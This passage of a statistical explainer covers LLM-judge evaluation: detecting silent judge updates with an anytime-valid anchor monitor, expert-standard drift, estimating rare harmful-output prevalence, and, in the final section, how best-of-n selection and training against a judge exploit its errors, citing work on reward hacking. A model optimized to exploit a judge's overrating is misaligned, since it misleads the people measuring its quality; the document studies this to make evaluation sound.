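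Measuring the shift once and subtracting it from every new score may not be an adequate substitute for rescoring. Zhang and Yang tested a slightly more flexible correction, a straight line from old scores to new ones, fitted on 24 hand-picked anchors. They required it to explain two thirds of the average shift on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. When fitted on at least 40 randomly chosen proposals instead, it usually passed for Qwen, but for Gemma it still failed in 77 percent of attempts with 80 proposals. The 24-anchor correction failed partly because the anchors were hand-picked. When Zhang and Yang later compared two commercial judges, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool, so a correction based on the anchors would probably have been too small.

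When the goal is an average, rescoring a random calibration sample works for all of these changes. The new residuals reflect how the new judge scores, whether it is more lenient everywhere or only on strong proposals. The estimate stays unbiased even with a judge like Mistral Small 3.2, which gives almost every answer the same score, but such a judge adds almost no precision. Rescoring doesn't help a team that uses the judge to pick individual outputs. Between the two Mistral versions, 59 percent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 percent changed.

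Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a new judge goes into use. Under their rule, a team rejects the judge if more than half of the anchors get the same score, or if it barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones. The team rescores old items if the ranking changes more than it does between two runs of the same judge, and recalibrates if only the average has moved. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing most of their data. The rule then gave sensible diagnoses for two commercial pairs, but they confirmed only one diagnosis on a full pool.

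### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

A team that knows the judge has been updated can rescore immediately. If it doesn't know, it sees only that scores have moved, which could equally mean the product has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that distinguishes between the two causes.

Li assumes a team uses a cheap judge to score every output and a strong judge to score a sample. The team treats the strong judge's scores as the truth. A main monitor combines both judges' scores and raises a *system alarm* when quality appears to have fallen on some topic. If a provider makes the strong judge harsher, this alarm can go off even though the product is as good as before.

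Li therefore adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with fixed expert labels. At regular intervals, the strong judge rescores one anchor, chosen at random. Since neither the anchors nor their labels change, only a change in the judge can cause a lasting change in its scores relative to the labels. With scores and labels between 0 and 1, Li measures this with the gap statistic

g = (S − Y + 1) / 2

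which is the residual with its sign reversed, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If judge and expert agree, g is 0.5. Before monitoring starts, the team averages g over all the anchors to get a baseline, g₀. The support chatbot's judge from the first section runs 0.06 too high, so its baseline is 0.53.

The monitor then places imaginary bets that the gap has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1. After each rescored anchor, the account that bets on a more lenient judge becomes

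new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × (g − g₀))

where b is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. A second account bets on a harsher judge, with g₀ − g in place of g − g₀.

With b = 0.5, a wrong pass multiplies the first account by 1.235, an agreement by 0.985 and a wrong fail by 0.735. The chatbot's judge produces these results 12, 82 and 6 percent of the time, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the bets are fair as long as the judge doesn't change. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching c times the starting wealth in a fair game of this kind is at most 1/c. The team can therefore check the wealth after every anchor without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Statisticians call such a method *anytime-valid*.

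If the judge scores R separate qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, the monitor keeps 2R accounts. To hold the total risk of a false alarm at or below α, it raises a *judge alarm* when any account reaches 2R/α. At α = 0.1, this threshold is 20 for one quality and 100 for five.

Small changes take a long time to detect. If an update raises the chatbot judge's wrong passes from 12 to 17 percent, the average multiplier rises to 1.0125, and reaching 20 typically takes about 500 rescored anchors. A team that knows the date of the update can detect the change much sooner by rescoring all 200 labelled answers at once and comparing each score with the stored one. If ten answers change from fail to pass and none change the other way, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

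Finally, the team uses a guard window to decide whether to attribute an alarm to the judge or the system. When the system alarm goes off, the team waits for W more outputs. If the judge alarm has also gone off by the end of this window, the verdict is "judge", and otherwise it is "system". Without the wait, a harsher judge could trigger the system alarm before there were enough anchors to detect the change. If only the judge alarm goes off, the verdict is always "judge".

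### What Li's experiments found

Li tested the monitor on two datasets with human ratings: HelpSteer2, which contains assistants' answers rated on five qualities, and TL;DR, which contains summaries rated on four. Each had 1,498 items. Li built 60 streams of 1,200 outputs from these items for each condition, and any change started at position 300. The main settings were 200 anchors, one rescoring for every five outputs, and α = 0.1 for each alarm. This cost roughly two thirds as much as scoring every output with the strong judge.

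In the version-update experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and gave scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher on eight of the nine qualities. The monitor detected the change in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams, after a median of about 500 and 555 outputs respectively, and never attributed it to the product. The new judge came from a different product line, although Li calls the change a silent version bump. The lack of wrong verdicts is also weaker evidence for the monitor than it seems, because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. A more lenient judge can also hide a real fall in quality.

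The strict-prompt experiment was a harder test. Li kept the model but told it to reserve top marks for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 qualities and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the TL;DR ones. In half of the 120 streams for each dataset, the product got worse at the same time. The monitor wrongly returned "system" in this many streams:

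| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The TL;DR results were better because the prompt lowered those scores more, so the anchors exposed the change sooner. In seven of the ten remaining HelpSteer2 errors, the product had also got worse, so the verdict was half right. The method makes the reverse mistake by design, so a verdict of "judge" doesn't mean that the product is fine. When both the judge and the product have changed, Li wants the verdict to be "judge", because the team must recalibrate before it can trust the system alarm.

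The monitor failed when it had too few anchors and rescored them too rarely. Li artificially lowered the strong judge's scores by 0.25, used a guard window of 50, and compared a set of 200 anchors, with one rescored at every fifth output, to a set of 50, with one rescored at every twentieth. In the 120 HelpSteer2 streams where the judge had changed, the larger set never led to a "system" verdict, while the smaller set led to one in 98. The slower schedule probably contributed more to this failure than the smaller set did, because it allowed only 45 rescorings in the 900 outputs after the change, compared with 180. In a separate test with the strict prompt and 200 anchors throughout, rescoring at every twentieth output instead of every fifth raised the median delay on HelpSteer2 from 430 to 830 outputs.

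Li also tested what he calls standard industry practice, a z-test at the 5 percent level that compares recent gaps with the baseline and is repeated after every anchor. It raised a false alarm in 75 percent of HelpSteer2 streams and 67 percent of TL;DR streams where nothing had changed. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so just 27 independent tests would produce at least one 75 percent of the time. Li's monitor raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 streams on each dataset. Page–Hinkley, a classical method for detecting changes, also raised few false alarms after calibration on 60 extra streams, but it detected the lenient update in only 8 percent of HelpSteer2 streams and 40 percent of TL;DR streams.

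These results come from a single-author preprint, and Li built the streams from two fixed datasets rather than from live product data. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so the monitor may still miss a change or detect it too late.

Li treats the baseline as exact because it is the average of the original judge's stored scores on all the anchors. This assumption may fail in live use. Ayyagari's judges gave different verdicts on reruns, so a single pass over the anchors gives a slightly wrong baseline. The bets are then slightly unfair, and a monitor that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce this risk.

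Anchors also become outdated as the chatbot's outputs change. If the chatbot now answers in Spanish and all the anchors are in English, a judge update that affects only Spanish answers will go unnoticed. Li's anchors are pooled across topics, which makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. New anchors from recent outputs would help, but experts have to label each one and the team has to recompute the baseline. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that a team should use anchors to detect a change and a random sample from the current pool to correct for it.

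### When the experts' standard changes

Expert labels can be reused with a new judge only while the experts would still give the same verdicts. Suppose the company decides in June that a correct answer about refunds must mention the 30-day limit. Its engineers would now pass 52 percent of the 200 labelled answers, down from 60 percent. The old labels still give a valid estimate of quality under the old rule, with any judge, but the company wants to know the quality under the new rule. If it labels another 200 random answers under the new rule and combines both sets, the estimate will be about 56 percent, which is wrong under both rules.

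Li's monitor can't detect this change. The anchors keep their old labels, so if the judge stays the same, the gap does too. If the company then adds the new rule to the judge's prompt, the judge becomes more accurate, but the judge alarm may go off because the judge no longer matches the outdated labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

The standard can also shift without anyone deciding to change it, for instance when new engineers join or when experts become stricter with practice. The company can check for this by mixing 50 old answers into the experts' queue without telling them which ones. If 10 verdicts change from pass to fail and 2 change the other way, the standard has probably become stricter (p ≈ 0.04). Some verdicts will change even under a constant standard, so the evidence is the imbalance between the two directions. If the standard has changed, the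 company needs new labels, but only for the answers that the new rule affects.

### Pin, log, rescore and split

Before scoring starts, the team should choose a dated or otherwise fixed model version and check its retirement date. OpenAI publishes these dates in machine-readable form. The safest choice is an open-weight judge on the team's own hardware, where the weights change only if the team changes them. Zhang and Yang identified their judge by its revision hash, a code for one exact version of the files.

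The team should then log the model version, full prompt, settings and time for every score. Some providers also return a fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that produced the response. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked it on every call to the main judge and cautions that without one, a fixed model name can't rule out a silent change. Some providers also report probabilities for each word or word fragment, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that these can reveal even a single step of fine-tuning. Such a test shows that the model has changed but not whether its scores have, so the team still has to rescore some labelled answers.

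If a provider announces that it will retire the judge, the team should finish scoring the pool and the labelled answers with that judge before it becomes unavailable. The team should also score the labelled answers with the new judge. If an update has already interrupted the scoring, the simplest repair is to rescore everything with the new judge. If that costs too much, the team can split the analysis at the update and correct each part with residuals from the judge that scored it. In the earlier example, the corrected scores are 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60 for the first half and 0.71 − 0.11 = 0.60 for the second. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each part.

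The same 200 labels can correct both parts if the answers were split between the parts at random. If the first part contains March's answers and the second April's, each needs labels from its own month, because the mix of answers may have changed along with the judge. When both parts share labels, their errors are correlated, so a bootstrap should resample each labelled answer together with both judges' scores. If the old judge is no longer available and never scored the labelled answers, the team can't correct the first part and has to rescore it with the new judge.

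## Estimating rare outcomes from few positives

The examples so far have involved outcomes common enough that 200 random labels include plenty of right and wrong answers. Safety evaluations often look for much rarer events, such as a chatbot giving a user instructions for a crime. The expert-labeled sample may then contain one such output or none, and the correction can fail even if the sample is random, the judge stays the same and nobody has tuned the judge on those labels.

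Suppose a pool of 100,000 outputs contains 200 harmful ones, a prevalence of 0.2 percent. A positive is now a harmful output, so Y is 1 when the experts call an output harmful and S is 1 when the judge flags it. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,996 | 2,156 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 97,804 | 97,844 |
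| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The judge labels 98 percent of the outputs correctly, but 93 percent of its flags are false alarms, and it flags almost eleven times as many outputs as are actually harmful. The company can afford 500 expert labels. A random sample of 500 outputs contains one harmful output on average, and about 37 percent of such samples contain none.

### How little the judge helps

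Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many labels a study needs when it also has cheap predictions. Their rule of thumb is that PPI++ reduces the number by a share equal to the squared correlation between predictions and labels. For a yes/no judge, the correlation follows from the prevalence θ, the sensitivity q1 and the judge's flag rate p:

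squared correlation = θ × (q1 − p)² / ((1 − θ) × p × (1 − p))

In the example the correlation is 0.24 and its square is 0.058, so the judge removes about 6 percent of the variance. The same judge would be far more useful if harmful outputs were common:

| Prevalence | Share of labels saved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 63% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 6% |

False alarms cause most of this loss. At a prevalence of 0.2 percent, a judge that caught every harmful output but kept its specificity of 0.98 would save only 9 percent of the labels. Raising the specificity to 0.999 and leaving the sensitivity at 0.80 would save 49 percent.

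With 500 random labels, the large-sample formulas give these 95% intervals around the true 0.20 percent:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ± 0.39 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ± 0.38 points |
| Difference estimator | ± 1.24 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 1.58 points |

The difference estimator does badly because every false alarm has a residual of −1, and false alarms are ten times as common as harmful outputs. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight of only 0.07. A different formula would not help much. Chen, Guo and Li point out that for yes/no labels and scores, PPI++ with the best weight already reaches the theoretical limit for asymptotically unbiased estimators. To do substantially better, the company has to change how it chooses which outputs to label or accept some bias.

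### When tuning the weight costs more than it saves

Even the 6 percent assumes that the company knows the best weight, λ, but in practice it estimates λ from the same few labels. The PPI++ paper proves that its method is never less precise than using labels alone, but only as the number of labels grows without limit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact variance for a finite number of labels and a very large pool.

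For labels and scores that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, they found that PPI++ with n labels beats labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). A cross-fitted version, which estimates λ on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half, has a higher threshold of 1/√(n/2 − 2). With 500 labels the thresholds are 0.045 and 0.064, so a correlation of 0.24 appears to be more than enough. At that correlation, 39 labels would be enough for the cross-fitted version under the Gaussian rule.

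Rare yes/no outcomes are a much harder case. The general formula for cross-fitting compares what the judge's scores contribute with the error in estimating their covariance with the labels. In the example, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many harmful outputs the judge flagged among the 250 labels in each half. The expected number is 0.4. Two thirds of the time there are none, and the estimated weight is zero or slightly negative. When there is one, the estimated weight is about 0.19, while the best value is 0.07. For this example, the formula gives a variance about 10 percent higher than that of the labels alone. The cross-fitted estimator would need about 1,340 random labels for the two variances to be equal.

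Using all the labels both to choose the weight λ and to compute the estimate causes two other problems. First, the estimate is biased. If the sample happens to contain flagged harmful outputs, λ is large and the estimate moves down, because the sample probably has a higher rate of flags than the pool. If it contains no harmful outputs, λ is zero and the estimate can't move up. In the example, the formula from Mani and colleagues gives an average estimate about 7 percent below the true prevalence. Second, the usual interval is calculated as if the company had fixed λ in advance. Its reported variance is never higher than that of labels alone, even when the actual variance is.

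Mani and colleagues also used their formula to work out which method is most precise for yes/no labels, depending on how often the judge flags an item and how often its flags and non-flags are right. Across the range of judge quality in their example, PPI++ was always the most precise with 50 labels, but no single method was with 20.

They then tested the estimators on two real datasets, redrawing small samples 50,000 times. On protein data with AlphaFold predictions, the correlation was 0.81, yet cross-fitted PPI++ improved on labels alone only with 20 or more labels, and the version without cross-fitting only with 10 or more. Under the Gaussian rule, these thresholds would have been about 8 and 4. On galaxy images, the thresholds were 12 and 6. Without cross-fitting, the protein intervals were narrower than those from labels alone, but with 20 labels they contained the true value only 87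 percent of the time. Cross-fitting improved coverage but made the error somewhat larger. None of these samples had more than 50 labels, and the problem is minor for a company with several hundred labels on a common outcome.

### A one-point error in specificity

With the true error rates, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.02156 − 0.02)/0.78, or 0.2 percent. The numerator, the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, is the small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in the false-alarm rate can swamp it:

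| Estimated specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | +1.46% |
| 0.98 (correct) | +0.20% |
| 0.97 | −1.10% |

With about 499 harmless outputs in the sample, the specificity estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points, so it will be off by at least one point in roughly one sample in nine. Rogan–Gladen would need about sixteen times as many labels to match the precision of using the expert labels alone. A sample without harmful outputs also gives no estimate of the sensitivity.

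Even if the company knew the sensitivity exactly, the estimated prevalence would be negative in about four draws out of ten. Many analysts would replace a negative estimate with zero. This brings that estimate closer to the truth, but it biases the average upward because it shrinks only the errors on the low side. In the example, the truncated estimates would average about 0.43 percent, more than twice the true value. A team that averages weekly estimates or adds up estimates for many topics should therefore keep the negative values until it has computed the average or total. Analysts can safely cut off the part of a confidence interval below zero, since prevalence can't be negative, but if the whole interval is negative, the result is an empty interval.

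### When the experts find nothing

If none of the 500 labelled outputs is harmful, the labels alone give an estimate of zero. PPI++ gives the same estimate, because labels that never vary have no covariance with the scores, so λ is zero. The estimated standard error is also zero, so both methods give a normal interval from 0 to 0. At a true prevalence of 0.2 percent, this happens so often that the 95 percent interval from labels alone covers the true value only 63 percent of the time.

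Two older methods for simple proportions avoid the collapse. The Clopper–Pearson (exact) interval excludes only the prevalences that would make a count as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. The Wilson (score) interval still uses a normal approximation, but computes the standard error at each candidate prevalence, so an estimate of zero doesn't make the standard error zero.

| Harmful outputs among 500 | Normal interval | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
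|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.74% | 0 to 0.76% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.005% to 1.11% | 0.04% to 1.12% |

The exact interval has at least 95 percent coverage at any prevalence, but it is somewhat too wide. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95 percent on average but can fall below that.

Often only the upper limit matters. When the experts find no harmful output among n labels, the one-sided 95% limit is the prevalence u at which (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/n. For 500 labels the limit is 0.6 percent, so the pool could contain about 600 harmful outputs.

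### Stratifying by the judge's flag

The judge may be a poor source of corrections here, but it is good at showing where harmful outputs are concentrated. About 7.4 percent of flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.04 percent of the others. The company can therefore label 250 outputs from each group and weight each group's rate by its size:

estimated harmful outputs = 2,156 × share harmful among flagged labels + 97,844 × share harmful among unflagged labels

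A sample of 250 outputs from the flagged group should contain about 19 harmful ones, enough for a useful estimate. If it contains exactly 19, the estimate is 164 harmful outputs in the whole group, with a Wilson interval of about 106 to 249.

The unflagged group contains the 40 harmful outputs that the judge missed, and in 90 percent of draws the 250 labels include none of them. The estimated total is then about 160. If the labels include one, it stands for 391 outputs, and the estimated total is about 550. The estimate is right on average, but hardly any estimates are close to the true total of 200.

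When the experts find no harmful outputs among the 250, the unflagged group adds nothing to the variance in the normal formula. The reported interval is about ± 0.07 points and reflects only the uncertainty in the flagged group. If the judge had missed 400 harmful outputs instead of 40, more than a third of draws would still include none of them, and in those cases the report would look the same.

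The exact upper limit for the unflagged group is 1.19 percent, which allows about 1,170 missed cases. These possible misses make up most of the upper bound on the total, since the flagged group adds at most about 250. They also leave the judge's sensitivity almost unknown. If the flagged group contains 160 harmful outputs, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 12 to 100 percent. Labelling more flagged outputs would measure the false alarms better but would not reduce the uncertainty about missed cases.

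To lower the upper limit on missed cases to 200, the experts would need to read about 1,465 unflagged outputs without finding a harmful one. If the unflagged group contained 40 harmful outputs, the experts would find at least one about 45 percent of the time, which would raise the limit above 300.

### Sampling by a graded risk score

Many judges return a risk score rather than a yes or no, and a harmful output just below the flagging threshold is easier to find than one the judge scores as entirely safe. Suppose 32 of the 40 missed outputs are in a middle band of 7,844 outputs, and only 8 are among the 90,000 with the lowest scores. The company can then sample from three groups instead of two. For each of several designs, the table gives the precision, calculated from the true counts, and the upper limit on missed cases when the experts find none.

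| How the company spends 500 labels | Typical 95% margin | Limit on missed cases if none found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ± 0.39 points | 600 |
| 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | ± 0.26 points | 1,170 |
| 111 flagged, 389 unflagged | ± 0.22 points | 750 |
| 148 high, 131 middle, 221 low | ± 0.17 points | 1,200 in the low band alone |

The last two rows use the most precise split for their groups. Better use of the risk score improves precision on average, but it doesn't improve the guaranteed limit on missed cases. That limit assumes nothing about the score, so it depends on how many low-risk outputs the experts read, and the simple random sample includes the most. A company that wants to track changes in prevalence would choose the three bands, while one that must rule out many undetected cases would label mostly unflagged outputs.

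Instead of using bands, a company can give every item its own known chance of selection and use inverse-probability weighting. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, which had run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to

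views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sampling favours risky items. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of being sampled, and new items without a score get a typical score. The risk score is used only for sampling, never as a label.

A simulation tested the design by repeatedly drawing 10,000 items from a set of 300,000, about 0.5 percent of which violated the policy. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46 percent. A company sampling by views alone (γ = 0) would need more than three times as many labels to narrow the interval as much. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15 percent.

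At γ = 4, violations made up 20 percent of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With this exponent, a sampled item with a risk score of 0.2 gets 410 times the weight of one with a score of 0.9 and the same number of views. A few such low-score items determined the estimate, so the 10,000 labels gave about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

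Making the risk score less accurate left the estimate unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63 percent. The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, barely changed, but the number of violations in the sample fell, so a team should monitor both. In production, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise the estimates are.

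Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, between 10,000 and 100,000 a day for each policy, so its estimates depend on the labels as well as the sampling. It can use each item's known chance of selection to correct the bias from choosing risky items, but not the bias from labelling them wrongly. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a labeller that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other content would overstate the rate by 90 percent. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. They estimate the labeller's error rates on human-checked items drawn with the same known chances, since errors may be more common on risky or popular content.

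They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. This is a sensible compromise for an accurate labeller, because always correcting adds variance, and estimating a small false-alarm rate takes many human-checked negatives. The judge in the running example is far beyond this limit, because its false-alarm rate of 2 percent is nearly as large as the 2.2 percent it flags.

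Some outcomes are so rare that even a large pool of outputs contains none. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards unusual text, then reweighted the results to reflect its normal behaviour. They tested this only on a small model that writes children's stories, using automatic measures such as reading difficulty. A similar study of harmful outputs would still need experts or a reliable judge to recognise them.

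### Accepting some bias

An estimator that uses outside knowledge about the judge may be slightly biased but vary much less. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such estimator, constrained maximum likelihood. It finds the prevalence, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make the six observed counts most probable, considering only error rates within set bounds. The counts are the number of calibration examples with each of the four combinations of label and score, and the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs in the pool.

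The bounds can come from earlier studies of the judge, but by default Shen and colleagues calculate them from the expert labels as 75% credible intervals, Bayesian ranges meant to contain the true rate with 75 percent probability. Narrower bounds reduce the variance further but are more likely to exclude the true rate. If the two intervals were independent and each contained its true rate 75 percent of the time, at least one would miss about 44 percent of the time.

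On simulated and real evaluation tasks, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than that of other unstratified methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30 percent lower than the strongest competitor's. The gains were largest when labels were few. These percentages are best cases, and a lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee that an interval around the estimate has the right coverage.

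When an outcome is as rare as in the example, bounds from the same labels are too loose to help much. Suppose the 500 labels contain one harmful output, which the judge flagged, and 499 harmless ones, of which it flagged 10. The equal-tailed 75% intervals are then 0.35 to 0.94 for sensitivity and 1.5 to 3.0 percent for the false-alarm rate. Given the pool's flag rate, these bounds allow any prevalence from zero to about 2 percent, so the estimate still depends on a single harmful output.

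Bounds from a large earlier audit could be much tighter. If the company knew that the false-alarm rate was between 1.9 and 2.1 percent and the sensitivity was 0.80, the flag rate would imply a prevalence between 0.07 and 0.33 percent. But if the false-alarm rate has since risen unnoticed from 2 to 2.5 percent, the judge will flag 2.66 percent of the pool. Under the old bounds, the method can attribute only some of the extra flags to false alarms. It counts the rest as harmful outputs, and the estimated prevalence more than triples, to about 0.7 percent.

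### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

A safety team may not need the exact prevalence if it can show that the rate is below an agreed limit, a. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The main risk to control is certifying an unsafe model, so the test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above a, and certifies the model only if the judge flags so few outputs that this assumption becomes implausible.

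At a failure rate of exactly a, the judge's expected flag rate is a′ = a × q1 + (1 − a) × (1 − q0). A naive test would certify the model whenever the observed flag rate was clearly below a′, as if the company knew q1 and q0 exactly. Feng and colleagues lower the cutoff to allow for the uncertainty in both. With n1 labelled failures, n0 labelled non-failures and a 5 percent risk of wrong certification, the cutoff is

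a′ − 1.645 × √( a′(1 − a′)/N + a² × q1(1 − q1)/n1 + (1 − a)² × q0(1 − q0)/n0 )

The middle term under the root causes problems when failures are rare. If the calibration sample contains no failures (n1 = 0), the term is undefined. If it contains one, the estimated sensitivity is either 0 or 1, so the term is zero and the test treats the sensitivity as known. The proof of validity doesn't make up for a lack of failures in the calibration sample, so a team would have to collect labelled failures elsewhere and assume that the judge detects them equally well.

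Suppose the company does know that the sensitivity is 0.80 and estimates a false-alarm rate of 2 percent from 499 harmless outputs. It could certify that fewer than 1 percent of outputs are harmful only if the flag rate were below 1.76 percent. The flag rate is 2.16 percent, so the test fails, although the true prevalence is only 0.2 percent. The lowest limit the company could certify is about 1.5 percent. If it also knew the false-alarm rate exactly, it could certify a limit of 0.3 percent. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

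The expert labels alone do better here. One harmful output among 500 gives an exact upper limit of 0.95 percent, which is low enough to certify the model at the 1 percent threshold.

Feng and colleagues derive conditions on the judge's quality under which their test is more powerful than one based only on expert labels. They acknowledge that it has less power than PPI-based tests, but defend it because it shows how the judge's error rates affect the result. Their main illustration uses a failure-rate limit of 25 percent and 100 expert labels, so a model near the limit would produce plenty of failures. At limits of 1 percent or less, a company with a judge like the one in the example would do better to use its expert labels on a random sample and report an exact upper limit on the failure rate.

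## Evaluating a model that was optimized against the judge

A company can also use its judge to optimize the chatbot's answers. It can generate several answers to each question and send the user the one with the highest score, or train the chatbot with the judge's scores as the reward. Both methods make answers that the judge overrates more likely to enter the target pool, so a calibration sample from before the optimization understates how much the judge overrates the answers in that pool.

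### The best of sixteen answers

Suppose labels and scores are continuous, and each judge score is the expert label plus an independent error:

S = Y + e

Y and e are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge is right on average, so a calibration sample of ordinary answers has a mean residual of 0.

The company now generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. S has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of S, so the winners' labels and errors each average half of that, or about 1.25.

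The difference estimator adds the old mean residual of 0 to the average score, which gives 2.50. This is twice the real improvement, from 0 to 1.25.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further splits the judge's error into bias and random noise. If half the variance of e were noise that changes each time the judge runs, scoring the winners again would lower their average from 2.50 to about 1.88, since only the repeatable half of the error would remain. Training probably exploits mostly this repeatable half, because random noise tends to average out over many updates.

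### When a regression still works

The company can still get the right answer here from the old calibration sample if it fits a regression of Y on S, which predicts the expert label from the judge's score, instead of averaging the residuals. In this example the fitted line is Y = S/2, so the prediction for the winners is 2.50/2 = 1.25.

This works because the company selected answers by S alone. Among answers with a score of 2.5, those that won their round are no better or worse on average than those that never competed. Selection makes high scores more common but doesn't change the distribution of Y at each score. PPI++ also gives 1.25 when the pool is very large, because its best weight λ is then the slope of this regression.

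For a yes/no judge, the equivalent of the regression is conditional calibration. Take the judge from the first worked example, which passes 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and suppose the chatbot has a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly. With 16 attempts, almost every question gets at least one passed answer, and the company sends one of those. About 82 percent of passed answers are correct, so the true accuracy is about 82 percent, and conditional calibration gives the same figure. The difference estimator gives 100 − 6 = 94 percent, and Rogan–Gladen gives an impossible 117 percent.

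### What breaks the regression

The company selects among answers to the same question, but the regression usually pools answers to all questions. Suppose instead that the chatbot always gets the same 60 percent of questions right and the other 40 percent wrong. Choosing among 16 answers then can't improve accuracy. The judge still passes at least one answer to almost every question, because it passes 30 percent of wrong answers. Conditional calibration again gives an accuracy of 82 percent, but the true accuracy is 60 percent.

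The regression's estimate can be too high or too low. In the continuous example, if half the variance of Y comes from differences between questions, the winning scores average 2.16, so the regression gives 1.08, while the true mean is 0.72. If half the variance of e comes from differences between questions instead, the regression still gives 1.08, but the true mean is 1.44.

Weighting can fix this. For each labelled answer, the company generates and scores more answers to the same question and finds F, the share that score lower. Best-of-16 selection makes an answer 16 × F¹⁵ times as common as before, so the company multiplies the answer's residual by that factor. But the weights are very uneven, and 200 labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 24 equally weighted labels would.

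The regression may also have to predict labels for scores higher than any in the calibration sample. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of an odd type that the judge scores 10 points too high, although its quality is only average. A calibration sample of 200 would contain no such answer 82 percent of the time, and the fitted line would still be about Y = S/2. As the company generates more answers per question, these rare answers win more often:

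| Answers per question | Mean winning score | Regression estimate | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.62 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.17 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 8.25 | 4.13 | 0.97 |

Between 100 and 1,000 answers per question, the judge's score doubles while the true quality falls.

Training can do more damage than selection. Best-of-16 makes an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so every kind of answer in the pool had some chance of appearing in the calibration sample. Training has no such limit, so a trained chatbot may routinely write answers that the original almost never wrote. The calibration sample may then contain none of these answers for weighting or regression to use.

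### How far the mean residual can move

A company that knows how much its policy has changed can calculate a limit on how outdated the old mean residual is. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average, over the new policy's answers, of ln(new probability / old probability)

The unit is the nat, and the divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical. Let scores and labels lie between 0 and 1, so that residuals lie between −1 and 1. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of answers. Since residuals span a range of 2, their mean can move by at most 2 × TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). Therefore

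change in mean residual ≤ 2 × √(KL/2) = √(2 × KL)

For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be much smaller. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 however large n is. But *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, so it is safe to use here.

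| Change in policy | KL | Largest possible change in mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| Very slight | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Slight | 0.005 | 0.10 |
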